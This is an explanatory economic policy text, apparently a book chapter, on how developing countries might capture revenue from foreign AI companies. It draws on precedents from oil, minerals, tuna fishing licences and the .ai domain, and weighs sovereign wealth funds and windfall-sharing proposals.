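A poorer state can also try to reduce how much money leaves the country. If the licence allows it, anyone with suitable computers can run a downloadable model without paying its developer for each use. The Philippine retailer could then spend part of its $10 million AI budget on Philippine staff, electricity and hosting.

Whether buying a server saves money depends mainly on how busy it is. A server with eight advanced AI chips might cost $300,000 and last four years, or $75,000 a year. Electricity, maintenance and part of an engineer's time could bring the total to about $130,000 a year. A shop that now spends $5,000 a year on AI would lose money by buying one. A retailer with millions of customer messages might keep several busy and save money, especially if most of the questions were simple.

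Smaller firms can share a server through a local hosting company, which pays Philippine tax on its profit. That profit may be small because competition between hosts keeps prices low. Much of the spending still leaves the country to pay for chips. The main gain goes to the retailer, whose lower costs can raise its taxable profit, and to customers if it cuts prices.

Governments can pay for shared computing themselves. India has long run a national cloud, MeghRaj, for government services. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years, subsidizes AI chips in private data centres for researchers and start-ups. By late 2025 the mission offered about 38,000 chips at an average of around ₹65 an hour and covered up to 40 percent of the cost.

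If users pay ₹65 after a 40 percent subsidy, the full price is about ₹108 and the government pays ₹43. If every chip were in use all year, the subsidy would cost about ₹14 billion, or roughly $150 million, which is two and a half times what a 3 percent tax on foreign AI would raise in India. The spending may be worthwhile if it produces good models in Indian languages or successful companies, but it will cost the government money long before it brings in revenue.

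Local computing does even less to recover a lost outsourcing contract. The Chicago bank can run the same downloadable model in Illinois, so it has no reason to send the work to a data centre near Manila. If the bank instead bought a finished service from a Philippine company, the Philippines could tax that company even if the computers were in Virginia.

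## What do oil, minerals and fishing licences show about charging foreign companies?

Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, and oil companies still drill there. Pacific island states, some with about 10,000 people, charge foreign boats $8,000 or more a day to catch tuna. Both collect a far larger share of the proceeds than a 3 percent digital services tax would, but their success depends on advantages that a country buying AI mostly lacks.

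### How states take resource rents

In most countries the state owns the oil and minerals underground, whoever owns the land above. A company needs the state's permission to extract them, and the state can charge for that permission in several ways.

A royalty is a share of the value of what a company extracts, owed even if it makes no profit. A rent tax takes a share of the profit above a normal return. Under production sharing, which Indonesia introduced for oil in the 1960s, the company pays the costs, keeps enough oil to recover them and splits the rest with the state. The state can also own part of the mine or oilfield and collect dividends, but it then usually has to pay part of the investment.

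Royalties are the easiest to check, because officials only need to know how much ore left the mine, its quality and its price. The other methods depend on costs, which a company can inflate by overpaying an affiliate for equipment or loans.

But a royalty works badly when prices fall. Suppose a mine has already repaid its construction costs with a normal return, and now costs $60 a tonne to run. At a price of $100, a 10 percent royalty and a 25 percent rent tax both raise $10 a tonne:

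| Price per tonne | 10% royalty | Company keeps | 25% rent tax | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | $14 | $66 | $20 | $60 |
| $100 | $10 | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| $64 | $6.40 | −$2.40, so it closes the mine | $1 | $3 |

At $64 the royalty turns a small profit into a loss, and once the mine closes the state gets nothing. The rent tax keeps the mine open but raises only $1. Many governments use both to get some revenue in bad years and a larger share in good ones.

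### Norway, Botswana and Grasberg

Norway has phased out royalties and taxes oil companies' profits instead. The companies pay the ordinary 22 percent company tax and a special tax that brings the total to 78 percent. Since 2022 they have been able to deduct investment immediately when calculating the special tax, and the state refunds the tax value of losses. If a company spends 100 million kroner on a well that finds nothing, the state bears most of the cost. This is close to the cash-flow tax that economists recommend.

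The state also owns shares in many fields and 67 percent of the oil company Equinor. The state's total net income from petroleum was about 1.3 trillion kroner ($130 billion) in 2022, when gas prices soared, but only around 700 billion kroner ($65 billion) in 2024. Norway can manage these swings because it doesn't need to spend the money in the year it arrives. It also has an official board that sets the oil prices used for tax, so a company can't cut its tax bill by selling crude cheaply to an affiliate. No such board could set a similar price for the use of a model's intellectual property, because there is no open market for it.

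Botswana relies more on ownership. It owns half of Debswana, the company that mines most of its diamonds, and De Beers owns the other half. Through dividends, taxes and a 10 percent royalty, the state receives roughly 80 percent of Debswana's profit. Diamonds have usually provided about a third of government revenue, or around $2 billion in a good year. A 2025 agreement raised the share of Debswana's diamonds sold by a state company from 25 percent to 30 percent, and the share will later rise to 40 percent. These sales give Botswana its own evidence of what the diamonds are worth.

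But even 80 percent of the profit is worth little if customers can buy a substitute. Debswana's sales fell by nearly half in 2024, partly because laboratory-grown diamonds had become cheap, and Botswana lost much of the rent even though it still controlled the mines. Downloadable models could similarly reduce AI companies' rents, and therefore the revenue from any tax on them.

Indonesia got better terms by renegotiating. The US company Freeport runs Grasberg in Papua, one of the world's largest copper and gold mines. For years the Indonesian state owned 9.36 percent of the local mining company. In 2017 the government stopped Freeport's exports of copper concentrate in a dispute over a new licence, and Freeport threatened arbitration. Under a 2018 settlement, Indonesia raised its stake to 51 percent for $3.85 billion, and Freeport agreed to build a smelter and kept running the mine, with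 rights that can last until 2041. The local company pays a 4 percent royalty on copper, 25 percent company tax and a further 10 percent tax on profit. Including dividends and export duties, the state received more than $4 billion in 2024.

### The obsolescing bargain

The Grasberg dispute followed a pattern that Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, had described long before in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He argued that the bargain between a foreign company and its host country tends to become obsolete. Before investing, the company can go elsewhere and doesn't know whether the project will succeed, so the host offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it and the host learns how profitable it is, so the host starts asking for more.

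Suppose a mine earns $200 million a year above its running costs, and the company needs $150 million of that to recover its investment with a normal return. Before construction, the state can ask for at most $50 million a year. After construction, the company would rather pay $190 million than abandon the mine. The extra $140 million is a quasi-rent, and if the state takes it, nobody may build the next mine. To protect themselves, companies ask for long tax guarantees and international arbitration before they start.

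Zambia's copper tax shows that a government has less power over foreign companies when it needs them to keep investing. In 2008 Zambia introduced a windfall tax on copper that rose to 75 percent at the highest prices. The copper price collapsed later that year, the companies warned of closures, and Zambia repealed the tax in 2009. The mines could not move, but the government still needed the companies to keep them open and expand them.

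An AI company that sells from abroad has no equivalent of a mine in the Philippines. Most of its sunk capital is in training and in data centres elsewhere. This still gives the Philippines some of the bargaining power that Vernon described. Because the training money is already spent, the hypothetical AI company would leave the Philippine market only if a tax on revenue exceeded 40 percent.

An AI company's reluctance to leave a country is less useful to the government than it looks, because the company can respond to a tax by raising its price. Zambia produces only a few percent of the world's copper, so a mine there has to sell at the world price and pay any increase in royalties out of its profit. Even if the mine could charge more, nearly all its buyers are abroad. An AI company sets its own price for the Philippines, so it can pass a tax on to its customers there, who are Philippine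 residents.

Bargaining power may also shift towards the AI company over time. When OpenAI gives Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, it is trying to win customers who could easily choose a rival. Five years later, an Indian bank may have built its software, staff training and records around one company's model. If the company then threatened to leave, the bank would have more to lose than it does now. Downloadable models limit this danger, but the best time for the government to set terms is probably before local firms become dependent.

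Data centres fit Vernon's argument better, since a company that has built one in Visakhapatnam can't move the building. India's tax holiday until 2047 resembles the guarantees that mining companies demand. But most of the cost of an AI data centre is chips and other equipment that last only about five years. If India raised its taxes, the operator could install the next set of chips in another country, so India's bargaining power wouldn't last for decades as it would with a copper mine.

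### The Vessel Day Scheme

Tuna fishing is a closer precedent, because foreign fleets can leave. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are eight Pacific states that sell these fleets access together: the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Under their Vessel Day Scheme, which began in 2007, they limit the number of days that large net-fishing boats can spend in their waters. Each member sells its share of the days and keeps the money.

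The group also sets a minimum price, which rose from $5,000 a day in 2012 to $8,000 by 2015, according to Saving Seafood (2015). A day now usually sells for $8,000 to $10,000, and the scheme brings in about $500 million a year, according to the regional news association PINA (2026). In 2010, before the minimum price, the members earned about $60 million. Higher tuna prices account for some of the increase, but the members also used to sell access separately, so fleets could push for a lower price from one island by threatening to go to another.

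Kiribati earned A$210 million (about $140 million) from fishing licences in 2024, according to the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026). From about 2014, fishing provided more than 70 percent of government revenue, though the share has fallen in recent years. Between 2015 and 2024, Kiribati collected between 12.7 and 29.8 percent of the value of the catch in its waters, a much larger share than a 3 percent tax on AI sales would take.

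Both extremes come from the last two years of that period. Fleets caught tuna worth $1,143 million in Kiribati's waters in 2023, but only $444 million in 2024. A 10 percent royalty would have raised $114 million in 2023 and $44 million in 2024. Licence revenue fell by just 2 percent in Australian dollars, because the fleets had paid for fishing days rather than for the fish they caught. A fixed charge is hard on a fleet in a bad year, but large fishing companies can absorb the loss more easily than Kiribati can.

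Groups of sellers often break up because each member gains by undercutting the others. Several features of the tuna fishery make that less tempting. Skipjack, the main species, moves east towards Kiribati in El Niño years and west in La Niña years, so no member can count on having the fish every year. Members can trade fishing days when the fish move. Boats carry satellite trackers and official observers, so a member can't easily sell extra days in secret. The group also controls so much of the fishery that few fleets can do without it. Over half of the world's tuna comes from Pacific waters that the scheme helps to manage, according to PINA's *Tokelau and the Parties to the Nauru Agreement react to New Zealand* (2026).

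The European Union's talks with Kiribati stalled from 2017 because the two sides disagreed over applying the scheme to European boats. The EU accepted the scheme in 2023.

Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of about 1,600 people, has shown the remaining members how much a small seller can lose outside the group. The members ended its participation in February 2026. PINA reports that almost no legal fishing has taken place in its waters since, and estimates that it had been earning about $8 million a year, or 46 percent of its budget. By June it had lost more than 60 percent of its fishing revenue, according to New Zealand officials cited by PINA. Officials from Tokelau and the group blame the expulsion on New Zealand's growing oversight of the territory's fisheries, but New Zealand says it has made no material change.

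The islands also overcame American resistance. The United States long refused to accept that coastal states controlled migratory tuna. When the Solomon Islands seized an American boat in 1984, the United States banned fish imports from the country. Kiribati then sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union, and in 1987 the United States signed a treaty to pay Pacific states for access. Under the latest terms, its annual payments have risen from $21 million to $60 million. The 2026 payment arrived in July, according to Islands Business' *Pacific Island parties receive $50.42 million under US Tuna Treaty* (2026). The US government threatens tariffs on countries that tax its technology companies, but it pays for fishing access to the Pacific states, which had something American boats needed and another buyer for it.

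Pacific states are now trying to earn more than fees. According to the head of the regional fisheries agency, their fleets take 61 percent of the value of the region's catch, up from 38 percent a decade ago (Houanihau 2025, *Tuna revenue fund education & health*). Some of these boats belong to joint ventures with foreign companies, so part of the profit still goes abroad.

### The .ai domain

Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people, already collects money from AI companies all over the world. It controls internet addresses that end in .ai, letters it got in the 1990s because of its name, and anyone who wants such an address has to pay for it.

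| Period | Revenue from .ai |
|---|---|
| 2023 | EC$87 million ($32 million) |
| 2024 | EC$104 million ($39 million) |
| 2025 | EC$230 million ($85 million) |
| January to August 2026 | EC$244 million ($90 million) |

The annual figures come from Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*. Anguilla's premier gave the 2026 figure in October, according to Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island reveal Trump's latest rebrand* (2026). The government had expected only EC$132 million in 2025.

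The .ai domain provided about 40 percent of the Anguillan government's current revenue in 2025, which the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Annual Economic and Financial Review 2025* (2026) puts at EC$579 million. The government planned to spend EC$631 million in 2026 (Government of Anguilla, 2026), and the domain had brought in 39 percent of that amount in eight months.

Anguilla can charge foreign companies for .ai addresses without a tax treaty, auditors or a permanent establishment, because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get the address. A US company, Identity Digital, has managed registrations for Anguilla since January 2025 in return for a small percentage, according to Anguilla Focus. If the California company that replaces the Manila call centre has a .ai address, it pays Anguilla but pays nothing to the Philippines.

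Vernon's bargain works in Anguilla's favour here. A start-up can choose among hundreds of other domain endings before it launches. Once it has advertised its .ai address and customers have learned it, moving is expensive, so most start-ups will pay to renew.

Anguilla's hold over new customers is weaker, as events in September 2026 showed. President Trump announced that the US government would call AI "super intelligence", and buyers rushed to Slovenia's .si addresses. Slovenia's registry recorded fewer than 2,000 new names in August and then 46,066 in a month, according to *Trump’s AI rename sends Slovenia’s .si domains to 20,000 in a day* (Constantin, 2026). At one registrar, new .si names outnumbered new .ai names by about ten to one in the third quarter, according to CircleID's *si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts*. But many of the buyers were probably speculators,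 and the median resale price of a .ai name still rose by 47 percent between the first and third quarters. Anguilla's technology minister said that .ai sales had grown in September and that he saw no meaningful move away from them.

Revenue had already slowed before the announcement. It reached a record EC$39 million in March but averaged about EC$24 million a month in July and August, judging by the half-year and eight-month totals. The minister expects it to roughly double in 2027 as Anguilla starts selling versions in other scripts and languages. Before the rapid growth of early 2026, the central bank forecast that the government's total revenue would barely change in 2027.

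A fall in domain revenue would hurt Anguilla more now because it has cut other taxes. In August 2025 it removed a 13 percent tax on goods, and tax revenue for the year fell by 9 percent. In 2024 a former premier warned against relying on the domain, saying "You can't predict how long this is going to last" (Hogan Lovells, *ai reaches the 1 million mark*).

Such sums would also be small for a larger country. Anguilla's revenue of $85 million in 2025 came to more than $5,000 per resident. In the Philippines, the same amount would be less than a dollar per person, and about 4 percent of what the country collects directly from outsourcing.

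### Auctioning access to a market

Governments sell companies the right to serve their residents. India's 2022 auction of the radio frequencies that mobile operators need raised about ₹1.5 trillion ($19 billion), payable over 20 years. The winning operators owe the same amount however many customers they have and whatever they charge, so in theory the fee doesn't change their most profitable price. A fixed fee for access could capture an AI company's rent without the price rise that a tax on revenue causes.

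India could in principle auction a limited number of licences to sell AI, but the government would have to create the scarcity by keeping competitors out. AI companies don't interfere with each other the way operators on the same radio frequency do.

The invented AI company might bid up to $8,000 a month, its whole surplus over running costs, to be the only seller. But competition from a rival would have saved its subscribers $6,000 a month, so the state's own residents would in effect pay much of the licence fee. They would also lose the choice of a better model, and an open market with VAT would cause fewer problems.

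### Which conditions hold for AI

The successful charges have several things in common, and a tax on AI sold in the Philippines shares few of them:

| Condition | Tuna | .ai addresses | Foreign AI sold in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over something scarce | Fishing rights in members' waters | The only source of .ai names | Access to Philippine customers only |
| Few substitutes | Few other waters have as much tuna | Few for established websites, many for new ones | The seller has much larger markets elsewhere |
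| Joint action | Eight states with a common limit and minimum price | Not needed | No group yet |
| Cheap monitoring | Trackers and observers | Payment comes before the address | Good for sales, poor for profits |
| Buyers who live elsewhere | Nearly all | Nearly all | None |

Monitoring is the most encouraging part of the comparison with oil, minerals and fishing, because the Philippines can already see much of what foreign AI companies sell there from VAT returns and card payments. It can't see how much profit they make, which favours simple charges on sales over taxes on profit.

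Control is the hardest to obtain. The Philippines does not control chips, models or US clients. It can block an AI company from serving customers in the Philippines, but those customers would then lose the service. By contrast, few people in Kiribati are affected when it refuses to sell a fishing day. A charge for training data, like the one India has considered, would depend on the scarcity of the data rather than on access to customers.

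Joint action would help with some problems. On the earlier crude estimate, the Philippines provides about $270 million of Anthropic's $68 billion in annual revenue. India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines together have about 7 percent of world GDP, so the same method puts their combined revenue for Anthropic at nearly $5 billion. Anthropic would be much more reluctant to leave all four countries than to leave the Philippines alone. The United States would also have to threaten four countries at once. However, Indonesia has already agreed not to adopt discriminatory digital taxes.

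AI companies could still add a common tax to their customers' bills. The Pacific states limit the number of fishing days, so fleets have to outbid each other for them. A group of countries that buy AI could not ration anything similar without making its own people worse off. The group also doesn't need a minimum tax rate to stop its members from undercutting each other, because OpenAI can't serve customers in Manila by selling more in Jakarta.

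Unlike oil and minerals, data centres can move from one country to another. Governments that compete for them with tax holidays and cheap electricity are in the same position as the islands before the Vessel Day Scheme. India, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines could agree on a minimum tax per megawatt and stop offering discounts below it. The agreement would be easy to monitor because a data centre's electricity use is hard to hide. But tuna boats have few other places to go, while a data centre built mainly to serve foreign customers could be located in Texas or the Gulf instead. The minimum would therefore have to stay below the extra cost of building there.

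## Could a sovereign wealth fund own a share of AI profits instead?

A state can get part of Nvidia's profit by buying its shares instead of taxing it. This doesn't require a treaty or for Nvidia to have a permanent establishment in the country, and nobody has to work out how much profit came from a chip in Virginia. Shareholders have a claim on a company's profit wherever its customers are. If a California AI company replaced a Manila call centre that served a Chicago bank, a Philippine tax on local AI use wouldn't reach the bank's payments, but the Philippines would benefit from them if it owned shares in the AI company.

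A sovereign wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies as a hedge, an investment that pays off when something else goes wrong. If AI takes over outsourcing work, the Philippines loses tax revenue, but AI companies may become more valuable. The government would spend part of the fund's return, but it would have to pay for the shares first.

### The size of fund required

The best-known example is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which receives the state's net revenue from oil and gas and invests only abroad. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue. The IMF puts the guideline for these withdrawals at around 3 percent of the fund's value at the end of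 the previous year, which is the real return Norway expects over the long term.

A real return is what remains after inflation. If a fund earns 5.5 percent in a year while prices rise by 2.5 percent, the state can spend about 3 percent of the fund without reducing its purchasing power. Norway used to assume a 4 percent real return and lowered the figure in its 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. It has recently spent less than the guideline allows, with 2.6 percent in 2025 and a planned 2.7 percent in 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026).

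To replace $1 billion a year indefinitely at 3 percent, a state needs $1 billion divided by 0.03, or about $33 billion. For the amounts of Philippine revenue calculated earlier, the fund would have to be this large:

| Annual revenue to match | Fund needed at a 3% real return |
|---|---|
| $12 million, from a 3% digital services tax on foreign AI | $400 million |
| $48 million, from VAT on foreign AI before credits | $1.6 billion |
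| $1 billion | $33 billion |
| $2.2 billion, the tax collected directly from outsourcing | $73 billion |

The first row supports the case for funds, because a $400 million holding of foreign shares would bring in as much as the digital services tax without giving the United States a reason to retaliate. The last row is the problem, because the Philippine government collects only about $70 billion a year in national taxes.

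If the government saved 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $5 billion, the fund would reach $73 billion in about 12 years at the same return. But the government ran a budget deficit of more than 5 percent of GDP in 2025, so it has no surplus to save. India's central government also runs a large deficit. Norway was able to build a fund worth about 490 percent of its non-oil GDP because its oil revenue exceeded what it chose to spend.

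### Maharlika and India's infrastructure fund

The Philippines and India already have state investment funds, but neither resembles Norway's:

| | Norway's fund | Maharlika Investment Corporation | National Investment and Infrastructure Fund (NIIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Norway | Philippines | India |
| Size | About $2.3 trillion | About $2.1 billion on paper | About $5 billion |
| Source of money | Oil and gas revenue | Two state banks and the government | The government for 49%, and mostly foreign investors for the rest |
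| Purpose | Financial return, all of it abroad | Return, plus growth and jobs at home | Infrastructure and companies in India |
| AI-related holdings | Large stakes in listed technology companies | None known | Data centres, but no known stake in a leading AI developer |

Maharlika had about ₱78 billion ($1.3 billion) at the end of 2025. *Maharlika wealth fund income inches up in 2025 despite higher expenses* (Manila Bulletin, 2026) puts its assets at ₱128 billion, but that includes ₱50 billion in capital that the government had not yet paid in. At 3 percent, Maharlika could contribute $39 million a year, less than 2 percent of what the state collects directly from outsourcing.

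The Philippines' Maharlika Investment Fund is not financed from a surplus either. Two state banks, Landbank and the Development Bank of the Philippines, supplied ₱75 billion that they could otherwise have used to support lending. The government's share is to come from sources that include central bank dividends and gambling revenue, according to the Department of Finance's *FAQs on the IRR of the Maharlika Investment Fund Act of 2023*. Without a fund, the government could spend that money or use it to borrow less.

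By the end of 2025 Maharlika had invested only ₱5.9 billion, in the electricity grid, a copper and gold project and a port operator, and held ₱71 billion in cash. Its chief executive, Rafael Consing, said in August 2026 that it did not plan to invest directly in AI companies because it was hard to tell which part of the industry would earn the best returns (Xinhua, *Philippine sovereign wealth fund has no plans for AI direct investment*, 2026). This is a good reason not to pick one AI start-up, but a weaker reason not to buy a broad fund of the world's listed companies, which requires no such choice.

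The larger obstacle is Maharlika's purpose. *Maharlika Investment Corporation*, published by IFSWF, an association of sovereign funds, says the fund's investments should contribute to economic growth, jobs and lower poverty. A port near Manila may serve those goals, but its owner will probably not gain when a Chicago bank buys AI. *Maharlika head outlines investment pitch ahead of November exit* (Tio 2026) reports that Consing was also trying to attract global investors. India's NIIF has done the same since 2015, and its investors include funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore. Both organizations bring foreign savings into their own countries, whereas a hedge against AI would invest a country's own savings abroad.

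India's central bank holds roughly $700 billion in foreign exchange reserves and the Philippines' holds more than $100 billion, mostly in safe bonds, deposits and gold. Switzerland's central bank keeps around a quarter of its foreign currency reserves in shares, including those of US technology companies. If the Philippines moved $10 billion from bonds to shares and earned 3 percentage points more, it would gain $300 million a year without any new saving. But reserves are meant for emergencies, and if outsourcing income collapsed, the central bank might have to sell dollars to support the peso when share prices were low.

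### What Norway, Qatar and Abu Dhabi own

Norway's sovereign wealth fund had 72 percent of its assets in shares by mid-2026, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG could ‘disappear’ if market collapses* (2026). Its largest AI-related holdings include Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

On 23 November 2026, Nvidia's shares rose by about 33 percent in a morning after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive. *Who Rules Norway's Oil Fund?* (Teige, 2026) calculates that the rise would have added €12.3 billion to the fund's stake if it still held as many shares as in June. The stake would therefore have been worth about €37.5 billion the day before.

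Norway has owned about 1.3 percent of Nvidia in recent years. If it still does, its share of Nvidia's profit is about $3.4 billion a year at the latest quarterly pace. That is more than the Philippines collects directly from its whole outsourcing industry. Nvidia does not pay out all its profit in dividends, so much of Norway's gain comes through the share price.

Norway's rules generally confine the fund to companies that are listed or about to list, while some of the largest gains from AI went to investors in private companies. Gulf states and Singapore were among them. A study by IE University in Spain, reported in 金融界's *地缘政治变局推动主权基金变身“国家战略引擎”！加速布局AI与半导体* (2026), lists these deals:

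| AI developer | State investors named in the study |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, from Abu Dhabi |
| xAI | MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority |
| Anthropic | The Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC, in a $13 billion round |

The study counted $404 billion of direct investments by sovereign funds in the 18 months to December 2025, about a third of them related to AI. It covers only disclosed deals, so the true total is higher.

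Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in its $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and at $965 billion in May 2026. The shares Qatar and Singapore held became worth roughly five times as much in those eight months, less the effect of new shares Anthropic issued in between. A small fund from a poorer country may never get an offer to join such a round, because the company chooses its investors.

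A sovereign wealth fund can get some exposure to AI profits by buying listed shares. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Norway bought shares when SpaceX, the owner of xAI, went public, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. But a fund that buys Amazon shares for the stake in Anthropic is mostly investing in warehouses, cloud computing and online retail.

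### Whether the hedge would pay

The price of an AI company's shares already reflects the profits investors expect. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and pay $200 for each share. If it does earn $10, the fund gets a 5 percent return, which it might have got from any other company. The hedge makes up for lost outsourcing revenue only if AI turns out more profitable than investors expected and the share price rises, for example to around $300 on earnings of $15 a share.

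Share prices do seem to reflect high expectations. Norway's central bank, which manages the fund, told the government in September that the biggest companies account for a larger share of the world's stock market value than of its earnings, which indicates that investors expect US companies to keep growing faster. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) adds that two earlier peaks in US concentration, in the late 1960s and around 2000, each preceded about a decade of weak returns. Two episodes are too few to forecast from, and the bank advises against capping its holdings of the largest companies.

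The profits of AI companies also need not move with Philippine losses:

| | AI companies earn more than expected | AI companies earn less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing shrinks | Taxes fall and the fund gains | Taxes and the fund both fall |
| Outsourcing survives | Taxes hold up and the fund gains | Taxes hold up and the fund falls |

The hedge fails in the top right case, which is quite possible. If several companies offer cheap models that can handle customer calls, the Chicago bank closes the call centre but no AI company earns much from replacing it. The saving goes to the bank and its customers. A fund that owned shares in thousands of companies would do better here than one that owned only AI developers, since it would own a little of the bank too. Such a fund would gain less if AI developers made large profits, but it is a better hedge against losing outsourcing because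 it doesn't depend on which company keeps the profit.

Even a successful hedge has to be large to replace much lost tax revenue. If Maharlika had put its whole $1.3 billion into AI shares and they had quadrupled, the $3.9 billion gain would have covered less than two years of tax revenue from outsourcing.

Losses can also be large. In a 2025 stress test, Norges Bank assumed that AI would fail to deliver the productivity gains investors expect, and estimated that Norway's fund would lose 35 percent of its value. In a similar test a year earlier, the estimated loss was 18 percent. A 35 percent fall would cut a $33 billion fund to about $22 billion, and its payout at 3 percent from $1 billion to $650 million. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the Norwegian fund, said in August that companies used to have separate problems but now "one thing" could sink many of them, according to Digi.no's *Tangen*. The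 fund lost more than $160 billion in roughly four months before early November, mainly on US companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026).

Buying the shares with borrowed money adds to the risk. Suppose the Philippines borrows $33 billion in dollars at 5.5 percent, which means paying about $1.8 billion a year in interest. If the shares earn a 3 percent real return and inflation is 2.5 percent, the return only covers the interest, leaving nothing for the budget. With a 5 percent real return, the state gains about $670 million a year on average. But in a 35 percent crash it would lose nearly $12 billion and still owe the whole debt. Lenders might also raise their rates at the same time, particularly if outsourcing revenue was falling too.

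The same comparison applies when a state uses its own money. A government with dollar debt at 5.5 percent can repay some of it and save that interest with certainty. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI policies, and recommends helping businesses use AI productively instead. The warning is about industrial policy, but it also applies to a share fund.

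### Nauru, Kiribati and Timor-Leste

A fund has to last for decades despite the risk that its own government will misuse it. Nauru and Kiribati, two of the Pacific states that now sell tuna fishing days together, both saved money from phosphate, a fertilizer, in funds that had very different outcomes.

Nauru's trust was worth about A$1.3 billion in 1991, or around A$130,000 for each of its roughly 10,000 people. By 2002 about A$138 million remained. The government had run large deficits and borrowed against the trust, which had put much of its money into hotels and offices, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne. In 2004 creditors took control of the properties. Nauru started a new fund in 2015, with foreign donors helping to oversee it.

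Kiribati set up its reserve fund in 1956, when it was still a British colony. When phosphate mining ended in 1979, the fund held about A$70 million. Kiribati is one of the poorest countries in the Pacific, but by 2023 the fund had grown to around A$1.3 billion. Outside managers invest the money in foreign shares and bonds, and recent governments have added some of their fishing revenue. If the fund paid out 3 percent a year, it would provide about A$39 million, less than a fifth of what Kiribati earned from tuna fishing licences in 2024, so it can supplement that income but not replace it.

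Timor-Leste shows that careful investment is not enough to preserve a fund if the government withdraws too much. Its Petroleum Fund, set up in 2005, publishes its accounts and holds about $18 billion, mostly in foreign bonds and shares. Its guideline also allows the government to spend 3 percent a year, but of the fund plus the expected value of future oil revenue. Governments have repeatedly withdrawn far more, in some years over twice the guideline amount. The last large field in production closed in 2025, and at recent rates of spending the fund could run out in the 2030s. Even Norway's manager, Tangen, is pessimistic about such funds. He said "Fortunes are always lost in the end" in a speech reported by IPE (2026).

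Operating costs also matter when the expected return is only 3 percent. The Philippine law caps Maharlika's operating expenses at 2 percent of the money it manages, so a fund at the cap would spend two-thirds of that return. Maharlika spent about 0.4 percent of its assets in 2025. Norway's fund spends about 0.04 percent, partly because it is large and mostly follows a market index.

### Shares that companies give away

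Poorer states would not need savings if AI companies or their home countries gave them a share. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued for this kind of sharing in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). They argue that AI may reduce demand for the cheap labour that helped poorer countries catch up, while a few companies in rich countries collect much of the gain. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do both when the winners live abroad, so they call for changes to international rules as well as national policy.

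The Windfall Clause is a way to share AI profits by contract. In their 2020 report of that name, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits they later earn, with "extremely large" defined relative to world economic output. A company that never earns that much pays almost nothing, so the expected cost of signing is low while such profits look unlikely. They also argue that US corporate law would let directors make the promise.

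Suppose a clause takes nothing from a company's profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If countries received shares in proportion to population, the Philippines would get about 1.4 percent of the money:

| One company's annual profit | Total payment | Philippine share |
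|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $260 billion, Nvidia's present pace | $1.4 billion | $20 million |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $150 million |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | $3.5 billion |

The clause would make up for the lost outsourcing revenue only if one company became several times more profitable than any company has ever been. AI could eliminate most call-centre jobs long before that. If ten companies earned $240 billion each instead of one earning $2.4 trillion, the total payment would fall from $251 billion to $12 billion. A lower threshold would help poorer states sooner but give companies more reason to refuse the clause.

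In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that the companies developing the most powerful AI let people and governments around the world buy their shares. This would remove the problem of private funding rounds that only favoured investors can join, but the Philippines would still need the money to buy shares.

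### Who would have to agree

The ways of getting a share differ mainly in whose consent they need:

| Method | Who has to agree | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy listed shares | The buying state, if the company's home country permits it | Norway and many others do this |
| Join a private funding round | The AI company too | Gulf and Singaporean funds have done this |
| Windfall clause | The company's directors, and in practice its investors | No leading AI company is known to have signed one |
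| Share in a US public fund | The US government | Under discussion, for Americans only |
| United Nations fund for AI | Governments and companies that choose to contribute | A request for $3 billion |

Buying listed shares is the only method a poorer state can start alone, and even this depends on US law. The United States generally does not tax foreign governments on dividends from US shares. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended this exemption for countries with digital services taxes and certain other taxes, though Congress dropped the provision before the bill became law. A state that taxed AI companies and owned shares in them could therefore lose some of its dividends in a dispute over the tax. The expert council that advises on Norway's fund has warned that foreign governments could tax the fund's holdings more heavily or, in extreme cases, confiscate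 them.

Americans have begun to debate a public stake in AI. In June 2026 President Trump said he would discuss giving "parts" of the leading AI companies to the American people, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A US fund could make matters worse for the Philippines, because the US government already threatens tariffs over taxes on American technology companies and would have another reason to if it owned part of them.

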